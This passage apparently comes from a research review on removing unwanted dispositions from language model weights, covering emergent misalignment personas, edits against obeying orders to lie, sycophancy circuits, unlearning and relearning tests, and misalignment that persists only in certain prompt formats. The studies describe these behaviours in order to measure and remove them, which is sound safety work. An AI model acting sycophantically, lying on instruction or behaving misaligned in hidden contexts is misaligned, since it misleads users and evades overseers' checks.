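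*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that methods for erasing knowledge from a model's weights mostly edit the MLP layers and overlook what the token embeddings already contain, and that editing the embeddings as well consistently improves the results.

Because of these other routes, a fall in probe accuracy at one layer can't replace a test of what the model writes. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text after applying LEACE to their seven traits, so it is unknown whether the erasure made the models any less sycophantic.

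## What happens when a disposition is edited out of finished weights?

A developer who wants to edit a finished model has to decide which weights to change. When researchers first tried finding where a model stores something and changing it there, they worked with facts, and the method did badly.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and located each one by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then patch activations from the undisturbed run back into a few layers, much as in the earlier experiment on attention heads and sycophancy. If most of the lost probability returns, those layers carry the fact.

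The researchers then used ROME, an existing method that changes one MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer instead. They tried it at nine layers.

Edits generally worked no better where tracing had found the fact, although they should have if location mattered. At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, the correlation between the tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

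This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can then override what the others add to the residual stream, just as four retrained components could cancel the other 96 in the earlier flattery example.

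### What later work found

How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit seems to vary from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that mattered most in tracing were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits also worked in layers where tracing found little. This comparison is coarser than the one with GPT-J because it matches whole layers rather than individual facts.

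A successful edit is poor evidence of where a disposition is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best edit to a model's internal representations for making it truthful. Editing a single attention head worked as well as fine-tuning the entire model, but the paper concludes that truthfulness was not located in that head and that the edit's success does not support the claim that it was.

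*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested whether localisation helps to correct the failures of models working as agents. For each of five model families, the researchers used the same corrections to train two small add-ons to the weights, one restricted to the layers that causal tests had picked out and one without that restriction. They describe localised editing as "neither miracle nor mirage". They had also written down two rules for predicting when it would work, but both failed on new model families.

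### A persona that existed before the bad training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran the most direct test on a disposition. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, and the disposition was emergent misalignment. Researchers often find the direction for such a trait by comparing a misaligned model with a normal one, so the direction may only describe what the training did. Nadaf extracted it from the normal model before any bad training:

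1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It reads this answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
3. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each case and subtracts one average from the other.

The answer is the same both times, so the difference reflects the model's representation of who is writing. Twelve pairs of prompts and 24 layers gave 288 such differences for each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code). For each subject, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured the differences. These directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them.

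The subspaces for the four subjects were similar. They overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. To check whether the persona subspace only captured reckless writers' style, Nadaf built an equivalent subspace from contrasts such as formal and casual writing. The two overlapped by only 0.18.

Adding the persona directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of equal length had no such effect, so the subspace was sufficient for the behaviour. Nadaf also examined three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. These results made the subspace look like a good target for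 removal.

### Three weight edits

To judge the edits, Nadaf measured how strongly the model preferred a bad answer to a good one of similar length:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

Nadaf tried to separate the disposition from the ability to portray a bad character on request, which a model needs for writing fiction. The method was to extract both, remove the portrayal part from the disposition, and ablate what was left. Had this worked, misalignment would have fallen much further than portrayal. The difference between the two falls was −0.23 in standardised units, with an interval that included zero, so if anything the edit harmed portrayal more. This was the least sensitive of the three tests, so a small separation remains possible.

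Another edit subtracted only the part of fine-tuning's change to the weights that lay along the persona directions. That part was 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment in any of the three models, so it evidently was not what made them misaligned. Its small size alone would not have ruled it out, because a small share can be important, as the six neurons behind the word "an" showed.

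The remaining edit was a projection of the kind described in the previous section, which stops weight matrices from writing along the persona directions. Nadaf then injected those directions into the edited model in increasing doses, reasoning that a model without the disposition should need a larger dose to misbehave. Misalignment returned at 0.15, the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of what was extracted lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

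The dose result is the weaker of these two findings. The edit changed what layers write, but an injected vector doesn't depend on any layer writing it, so the later layers could be expected to respond much as before. The 97% figure is stronger evidence. If nothing in the model could still write to the cleared subspace, the second extraction would have found nothing there, so some source must have escaped the edit. But the figure compares only directions, so it does not show how strong the re-formed signal was.

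### Removing the same directions at other times

Nadaf also removed the subspace from the activations of a misaligned model while it ran. This eliminated 36.0% of the misalignment (interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while removing a random subspace made no difference. The subspace therefore contributed to the behaviour, but most of the misalignment remained after its removal.

Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning had a far larger effect. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, and the rate of that behaviour fell from 90.2% to zero. Both measurements use the same alignment score, so anything that improved every answer would have lowered both. Nadaf cannot say whether the model had lost a bad disposition or the ability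 to represent a bad character at all.

When Nadaf instead blocked the weight updates that lay along the same directions, the model gave 26.6% misaligned answers, against 26.7% without the block. One possible reason is that the original model already has neurons that write "reckless author" into the residual stream. Training could make these neurons fire more often by changing the signals that reach them, without changing what they write. Removing the directions from the activations would still work, because the neurons' output would then have no effect however often they fired. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, though, so they are not a clean comparison.

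Nadaf reports a more promising target for editing, the write core, which is a set of eight shared directions computed from the weight changes in the three misaligned models. Fine-tuning changes the weights about a hundred times more along these directions than expected by chance. Blocking such changes during training lowered the margin by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for random directions, but it also made the model much worse at portraying a bad author on request. Nobody has yet edited the write core after training. All three weight edits used the directions in which the model represents the persona, which barely overlap with the directions along which fine-tuning wrote the persona into the weights.

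The study's failures therefore rule out less than they may seem to. The study covers only one model, one fine-tuning method and one way of choosing what to edit. Nadaf also judged the weight edits only by the margin and did not have the edited models write answers.

### Orders to lie

Nadaf modelled the removal and injection tests on work by Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls refusal. Editing has since partly worked on two other behaviours.

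Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tried to make models disobey orders to lie. They put 25 general-knowledge questions to a model, asking for a false answer in one version and a true one in the other. They then measured how active each input to each weight matrix was in the two conditions, and scored every weight W in proportion to

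|W| × (activity when told to lie − 2.7 × activity when told to be truthful)

Suppose a weight has a size of 0.5 and its input has an activity of 10 when the model is told to lie. If the activity is 2 when the model is told to be truthful, the weight's score is 0.5 × (10 − 2.7 × 2) = 2.3. If it is 4, the score is 0.5 × (10 − 2.7 × 4) = −0.4. The researchers multiplied the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by a single number, which they chose by testing. Depending on that number, the edit weakened the weights, set them to zero or reversed their signs.

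Editing the weights of five models with three to eight billion parameters raised their average share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9% on a benchmark where the system prompt orders the model to deceive. Steering reached 78.7%, and adding an instruction to be honest reached 77.4%. The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant in three of the five models.

A separate edit targeted orders to give sexist answers. It reduced the share of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%, slightly lower than the 30.2% achieved by an instruction to be fair. Combining the two reduced it to 11.9%.

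The edit against lying also made four models 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to comply when a user had a legitimate reason to want a false statement. They mostly corrected the facts instead. The edit did not affect lies that a model told because it had an incentive to lie. In conversations of several turns, honesty rose from 21.4% to 90.3% in Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 58.4% to 51.3% in Falcon3-3B.

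In Llama, the edit against sexism also made the model more honest when ordered to lie, even though the researchers built the edit without any prompts about lying. They conclude that part of what the edit weakens is a general mechanism for following such orders. The edit can therefore succeed without changing anything specific to lying or sexism.

An older selection rule picked almost entirely different weights (at most 4% of those chosen by either rule were chosen by both), and editing them still raised honesty to 76.6%. The new rule is better, but evidently more than one set of weights can be edited to make a model more honest.

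### Curly brackets

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the editing. Their agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that solves equations. Its task was to raise the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference answer.

The agent found that the model was losing points because it often left out the curly brackets that always enclose exponents and subscripts in the references, as in x^{2}. In three runs, the agent found three different ways to correct this.

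| Edit | Weights changed | BLEU, second-order equations | BLEU, polynomial equations | Correct second-order solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% |
| MLP columns in layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80% |
| Two rows of the embedding matrix | 3,072 | 0.571 | 0.886 | 84% |
| MLP columns in layer 27 | 130,335 | 0.551 | 0.884 | 84% |
| Random columns in layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.463–0.468 | 0.361–0.364 | 82–86% |

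The largest edit changed 0.0084% of the model's weights. Random edits of equal size and a random direction written into the columns the agent had chosen both did almost nothing. The notation also improved on two sets of problems the agent had never seen. Prompting the model to use the reference style failed. On one of those sets, none of its 119 answers to second-order equations used the bracketed subscript.

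By these tests, the edits clearly succeeded, though the habit they targeted was very small. They did not improve the model's mathematics, but the agent had not been asked to do that. One edit worked at anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5 times its full strength, but at 1.5 times, the share of correct second-order solutions fell from 88% to 40%.

The agent contributed mainly by finding where and how to intervene. In a second task, classifying emotions, an ordinary statistical method scored about as well as the agent once the researchers specified which weights the method should use.

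### "Wait, let me reconsider"

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, has a more troublesome tic. It often repeats phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of space. Earlier in 2026, Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra directly edit 131,072 of Qwen's weights. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

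Astra traced the loops to a direction u that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It changed 64 columns of each layer's output matrix W to

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

The edit subtracts uuᵀW six times. The first subtraction removes the signal and the other five reverse it, leaving it five times as strong as it was, so the edited columns now push against the loops.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) supplied the control that this experiment lacked. Syed trained only a small number of weights, chosen either at random or because the loss was most sensitive to them. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4%. Training 1,398 sensitive weights raised the score to 42.9%, while training the same number of random weights raised it only to 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra had changed, the random choice worked nearly as well as the sensitive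 one (43.4% against 45.5%), so success with that many weights is very weak evidence of where the habit is.

Syed's best edits were also in a different place from Astra's, mostly in the first three layers. Their main effect was to add nearly the same vector at every token, in directions almost at right angles to u. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) asked Claude to repair the same model. Claude intervened at the output, making the choice of the next word more random and adjusting the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. The extra randomness alone gave about 21%.

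So edits at the beginning, middle and end of the network all worked against the same tic. This may encourage developers, since they don't need to find the one right place to edit. But it also means that we can't tell from any of these edits where the tic came from.

The higher scores are also easy to misread. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, reproduced Astra's result, with accuracy rising from 7.6% to 51.7%. They then switched off the reasoning mode of the unedited model, without changing any weights, and it scored 48.6%. That is 93% of the gain:

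(48.6 − 7.6) / (51.7 − 7.6) ≈ 0.93

The edit mostly let the model finish problems it could already solve. This is good news for someone who only wants to stop the loops, but a benchmark is a poor way to judge an edit if the habit was lowering the model's score on it.

Stopping the loops in one kind of task did not always stop them in another. After Syed trained 139,750 weights on mathematics, the model finished its reasoning on 1,244 of 1,319 school-level word problems, up from 18. But it finished on only 36 of 164 programming problems, down from 61. With Astra's edit, it finished on 105 of them.

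### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation can be read off from them.

| Study | Target | Where the edit fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Broad misalignment after narrow training | No edit removed it, and one did at least as much harm to the portrayal of bad characters |
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | Obeying orders to lie or to be sexist | Some legitimate requests failed, and lying for an incentive continued |
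| Koltcov and colleagues | Leaving out curly brackets | Higher strengths damaged the mathematics |
| Syed | Endless reconsidering | The model looped more often on programming problems |

Nadaf's stricter testing explains some of the difference. Nadaf tested whether the disposition could be brought back, while the other three mainly tested whether the model behaved differently on new prompts. A model edited against lying might well lie again if someone injected the right direction. But stricter testing can't be the whole explanation, because two of Nadaf's edits failed even to reduce the behaviour.

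How a model acquired a habit could also affect how easily the habit can be removed, although none of these studies compares the same habit acquired in two different ways. Nadaf's models acquired theirs in a short fine-tuning run. A developer who has kept the original weights can subtract the entire change made by such a run, but removing only part of it failed. The other habits came from the models' ordinary training, with no separate change to subtract, yet they were easier to suppress.

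The breadth of the disposition fits the results best. The missing bracket is a choice between a few tokens at a recognisable point in a formula. An order to lie is more general, but it appears in the prompt, so the model must process it before it can obey. A misaligned persona can affect an answer on any subject, without a cue. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. They tried to add a disposition, using a method designed for editing facts to make a model score business proposals as particular experts would. Exact matches with the experts' scores rose from 17.9% to 27.9%. For one expert, they rose from 9.4% to 20.3% with editing and to 45.9% with fine-tuning.

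However, breadth is confounded with the type of edit. Nadaf made precise cuts along a few directions that seemed to represent the trait. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues changed up to 4% of every attention and MLP matrix, at a strength tuned for its effect on behaviour. Several other successful edits also worked by adding a push in the opposite direction, without having to remove the original cause. An equally blunt edit might have reduced the misalignment in Nadaf's models too, perhaps with more side effects. Applying the graded masks to those models, or editing the write core after training, would test this.

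## What does removal cost, and does it last?

After editing a habit out of a model, a developer will probably test for the habit again and run a few standard benchmarks. Both results can look good even if the edit has weakened a useful ability that relied on the same weights. The habit may also survive in settings the developer didn't test, or return after further training.

### One circuit behind several biases

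Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested whether the attention heads behind sycophancy also produce other biases. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, meaning a piece of text that points to one option without offering real evidence for it. There were four types:

- The user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is B").
- The prompt contains a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.
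- The prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
- An example earlier in the prompt shows the same question with a wrong answer.

The researchers took questions that a model got wrong only when the cue was present and patched one head at a time, as Chen and colleagues had done for stated opinions. They ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected, then patched the top eight together on further questions. This corrected 69% to 92% of the answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, pooled over the four types of cue. Patching eight random heads corrected at most 8%.

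A pooled figure could be high even if the circuit handled only the most common cue. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues left out one type of cue when choosing the heads in two models. The chosen heads still corrected 60% to 98% of the errors that type had caused, which is good evidence that the biases share a circuit in those models. But the effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, and the circuit contributed only modestly to sycophancy outside multiple-choice tests.

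Like most of Chen and colleagues' opinion heads in Llama, these heads existed before the models were trained as assistants. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the assistant version barely changed how often it followed a cue. Training a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format about as often as a fully trained assistant.

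In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of models at different stages of training. Every pretrained model deferred to claims in its prompt, but the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent until later training. Even so, Gupta and colleagues reversed 75% of these retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama by patching the attention heads they had identified after a user had objected. Later training seems to have reused an existing circuit, at least in part, so the second behaviour may not be easier to remove separately.

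### What goes with the bias

Gupta and colleagues also weakened the circuit's input by multiplying the model's attention to the cue by 0.1 in every layer. In Gemma-2-2b, this removed 75% of the extra wrong answers caused by users' mistaken suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. For example, if a correct suggestion would have raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, it would now raise it only to about 57%. In a smaller test on Llama, the two figures were 85% and 60%.

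Some loss was inevitable, because the intervention hides most of the suggestion whether it is right or wrong. A finer cut might do better. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, set just 1,000 weights to zero in each of two models with seven and eight billion parameters. To choose them, they estimated how much less likely a sycophantic answer would become without each weight w:

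score = average of −w × (∂ℓ/∂w)

Here ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answer, and the average covers 512 such answers. Shapira and colleagues excluded weights that seemed important for ordinary questions and instructions, then removed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest scores.

Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and under kinds of pressure that the 512 examples did not contain. Reading comprehension, factual recall and code generation stayed close to their original levels. But the models became less likely to accept a correction from an expert, a reference work or a tool, even when the correction was right. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved such sources.

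In a second test, Shapira and colleagues chose another 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third were the same as before. By comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore share some but not all of their most important weights, so removing a different set might separate them better.

The same trade-off appears between finished models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. A developer who looked only at the first comparison would conclude that Opus 5 was the better model, and would miss that it also rarely adopts answers from such sources.

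*THESIS-MoE* (2026) examines three mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some of their MLPs. Subtracting a constant direction at the components linked to sycophancy removed between 31% and 42% of the push towards the user's opinion, but the models kept only 65% to 75% of their original performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### A cost that benchmarks can miss

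Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether changing a model's manner affects its accuracy. They rewrote the model's answers in real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten answers.

The main finding is that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points. That increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The average rose to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs.

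Two of the most common benchmarks gave almost no sign of this. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up in every model except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these two tests would probably have concluded that the change in manner was harmless.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining on these conversations would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style, and error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Adjusting for answer length reduced the average increase only to 6.99 points, so shorter answers did not explain the result either.

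This experiment added a trait, so it doesn't measure the cost of removing one. The results for cold training are mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to remove canned empathy. Shared machinery can also help the developer. For example, suppressing the "provocative" latent might reduce both misalignment and undesirable validation, since the latent increased both. But changing a model's style can affect far more than its style, so the developer needs to test for such links.

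### Does finding the part first make the cut cleaner?

If a habit and a useful ability rely on partly different weights, locating the habit before removing it should reduce the damage to the ability. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested four ways of doing this. These tests targeted facts and concepts rather than dispositions, and other parts of the study dealt with programming skill.

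| Method | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting weights into components, with a reward for ones that can be deleted cleanly | 34 facts in a model with 67 million parameters | Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged other facts or general text |
| Splitting only the weights relevant to a target | The directors of films, in Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy fell from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before neighbouring film facts suffered |
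| Using sparse-autoencoder features to guide the edit | Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland, in Gemma-2-2b | Inconclusive, because edits to some random features also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge |
| Resetting the embeddings of particular names | 27 subjects in a model with 67 million parameters | Recall fell to 0.06, but the method needs names that have their own tokens |

In the film experiment, deleting the located components was more specific than deleting random ones, clearly in one run and slightly in another, so the search had found something relevant. But it could remove only about a quarter of the model's accuracy before other film facts deteriorated. An untargeted method, which retrains the model to scramble its activations on the target text, removed about 0.70 of accuracy. Proud and Fram did not check how much damage the untargeted method had done by then, so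 this comparison is not quite fair to localisation. Overall, they conclude that none of the four methods clearly beat untargeted edits.

As with facts, a localised edit to a disposition is worthwhile only if it removes more of the habit than an untargeted edit that does the same amount of damage. The figures for facts don't apply to dispositions, though. Removing a fact means making sure the model can't produce it in any form, whereas a model that has lost its goblin habit may still know everything it did about goblins. In that respect, a habit may be easier to remove. But after removing a fact about one film, the obvious check for damage is whether the model still knows facts about other films, and it is much harder to list what removing flattery might affect.

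Cao and colleagues offer a way to measure how far an edit stays on target. After decomposing a weight matrix, they chose target features in the activations, removed the components that most affected them, and used a separately trained sparse autoencoder to see what had changed:

localisation = (change in the target features) / (change in the other features)

They then divided this score by the score for removing the same number of random components. In Qwen-3-8B, the result was 6.7 for a single target feature and 11.1 for several at once. An earlier decomposition method, which Proud and Fram adapted for their 34 facts, scored 0.9 and 0.8, so it did no better than removing random components.

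The absolute scores were still low. For a single target in Qwen-3-8B, localisation was 0.053, so the target changed only about a twentieth as much as the other features. An edit can therefore be much more precise than a random one and still mostly affect features other than its target. Cao and colleagues edited one matrix per model and measured activations instead of answers, so it is unclear how much of the unintended change a user would notice.

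### Has the habit gone, or is it hidden?

A model may stop showing a behaviour or a piece of knowledge because its weights no longer contain it or because something now blocks it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a relearning test that helps distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a developer has made a model forget the dates of 1,000 events. A tester retrains the model on 800 of the dates, then asks about the other 200. Knowing when one event happened says almost nothing about the date of an unrelated one, so the retraining can't have taught the model those 200 dates. If it can suddenly give them, they were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger measured this as

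recovery rate = (accuracy of the edited model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of the three removal methods tested, so the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

Removal worked better on facts learned later. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. One method left most of the information recoverable, but with the other two the recovery rate was below 35%. Accuracy after retraining must therefore also have been below 35%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have left almost nothing. This is hopeful for tics that arise late in training, though the result comes from a single set of invented facts.

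The test has to be changed for habits, because retraining on answers full of goblins will teach any model to mention goblins, including one that never did before. It should measure whether the edited model picks up the habit faster than a model that never had it. Researchers call this advantage "savings", and *Lost but not erased* (2026) uses it to look for traces of a forgotten first language in speech models.

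*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same effect in language models. Models adapted faster to a type of data they had been fine-tuned on before, and the longer the earlier fine-tuning, the faster they adapted. After harmless training had apparently removed a model's emergent misalignment, a few steps of harmful training restored it.

Fast results can be misleading, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in the length of the training answers explained most of why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. Comparisons of how much comes back also depend on how much each method removed, because a method that leaves more of the target behind has less to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where they have removed nearly the same amount, and its own method still allowed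 less to come back than the others did.

Some methods may come close to real removal. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers made models forget a tenth of a dataset, retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten part, and compared them with a model that had never seen any of it. The models treated with the best combination of methods stayed close to that model throughout the retraining.

### Ordinary training can bring a habit back

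A removed habit can return without anyone trying to restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that training on harmless data containing none of the removed material can bring the habit back, and attributes much of this to similar syntax in the data and the removed material.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this with an edit to style. They changed the weights of five models to strengthen a direction for brevity, then fine-tuned the models on general instructions that did not specifically ask for long answers. With L for the average length of an answer in tokens, the share of the edit's effect that survived was

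P = (L_original − L_retrained) / (L_original − L_edited)

| Model | Original length | After the edit | After fine-tuning | Share kept (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |

The three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen lost most of it, and SOLAR lost all of it. When Glass and colleagues used reinforcement learning on different data instead, all five models stayed brief.

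The edit was still present in every case. Across the study, which also included a second behaviour, fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of what the edits had changed in the weights. The old behaviour had returned through other changes to the weights, much as Nadaf's persona direction re-formed after an edit meant to clear it. A developer who checks only that the edited weights are intact would not notice that the behaviour had returned. The brevity edit strengthened a direction instead of deleting one, so an edit that removes a tic might be more or less durable.

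### Habits that survive in certain contexts

A habit can also seem to be gone because the test prompts do not trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions. They were about ten times as common when the prompt's format resembled that of the insecure-code data, though the rate was still only 0.41%.

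The gap was far wider when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start. When insecure code made up a fifth of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions but to 22.3% of those in the familiar format. The harmless examples had apparently taught the model mostly to behave well in certain contexts rather than in general.

Dubiński and colleagues tested further training and mixed data, not weight edits, so their rates can't predict how often an edited habit would survive in this way. But the risk is plausible for a tic. Zhao and colleagues found that a goblin habit can stay tied to the system prompt a model learned it under, and a test without that prompt would barely detect it.

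### How to judge a claim that a tic is gone

Suppose a developer reports editing out a model's habit of comparing things to orchestras. The table shows hypothetical results from checks that each used 2,000 prompts.

| Check | Original model | Edited model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted orchestra comparisons on ordinary prompts | 12% | 2% | 11% to 13% after 20 random edits of the same size |
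| Other unwarranted metaphors | 9% | 14% | 8% to 10% after the random edits |
| Correct answers to questions about real orchestras | 91% | 90% | 90% to 91% after the random edits |
| Unwarranted orchestra comparisons in the setting where the habit arose | 30% | 19% | 29% to 31% after the random edits |
| Unwarranted orchestra comparisons after brief retraining | Not needed | 10% | 3% in a model that never had the habit |

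1. **Drop against baseline.** The fall from 12% to 2% is much too large to be chance, since the standard error of each figure is below one point. The developer needs a saved copy of the original model to make this comparison. Wu and colleagues record that Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version under the same name, three days after release, and anyone who measured "the same model" twice that week may have measured two.

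2. **Matched random control.** None of the 20 random edits lowered the rate below 11%, so general disturbance doesn't explain the drop. Answer quality needs checking alongside the rate, because *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that at high strengths an intervention can lower sycophancy partly by making the answers worse.

3. **Related traits.** Knowledge of orchestras is intact, but other needless metaphors rose by 5 points. The edited model seems to have replaced about half of its orchestras with something else. A developer who counted only the word "orchestra" would have reported twice the real improvement. The list of related traits should also include useful abilities that might share the same parts, as accepting corrections does with sycophancy.

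4. **Unusual contexts.** The habit first arose in a setting where the model played a lecturer, and there it has fallen only from 30% to 19%. Other settings worth testing include long conversations, other languages, and the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

5. **Return after retraining.** The tester trains the edited model on 50 history answers that contain orchestra comparisons, then counts the comparisons in answers about science. The rate rises from 2% to 10%. A model that never had the habit also starts at 2%, from the occasional stray comparison, and reaches only 3%. The edited model has kept something that makes the habit easy to relearn.

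On these results, the developer has suppressed the habit in ordinary use but has not removed it. Suppression may be good enough for a chatbot whose weights only the developer can change. It would be a poor basis for claiming that released weights are free of the habit, because other people will train the model further and use it in settings the developer never tried.

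## Is it easier to prevent a disposition than to remove it?

To remove a trait after training, a developer has to separate it from everything the model learned alongside it. During training, the model may not need to learn the trait at all, because very different weights can reach the same loss on the training examples. Suppose every example shows an assistant flattering a poet. A model could fit these examples by learning to flatter everyone or by learning to flatter only poets. The loss would be the same, but only the first model would also flatter other people. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training objective alone does not determine which solution a model reaches, so a developer has to add something that does.

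### Supplying the trait from outside

Anthropic's preventative steering, which can seem counterintuitive, adds the unwanted trait direction to the activations during training and stops when training ends.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the training answers call for a reading of 3 along the flattery direction. The weights contribute w, which starts at 0, and the developer adds s. The loss is

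L = ½(3 − w − s)²

Training changes w until w = 3 − s. Without steering, s is 0, so w ends at 3 and the model has learned to flatter. If s is 3, the loss is 0 from the start, so training leaves w at 0. When the developer stops steering, the reading goes back to 0.

Anthropic compared prevention with removal on datasets that give models bad traits. One contained mistaken answers to maths problems, and a model trained on it became more evil and sycophantic and made more things up. Steering the model towards a trait during training limited how much of the trait it acquired, with little or no loss on MMLU, whereas subtracting the trait's direction from the activations after training could lower the MMLU score. A likely reason is that subtraction disturbs the activations whenever the finished model runs, while preventative steering is applied only during training.

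Preventative steering worked less well in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It reduced a model's cheating on arithmetic puzzles but did not end it. The developer also needs to have a direction for the trait before training starts.

### Naming the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting describes the trait in a prompt during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect.

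They explain this much as Anthropic explains preventative steering. The prompt makes Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

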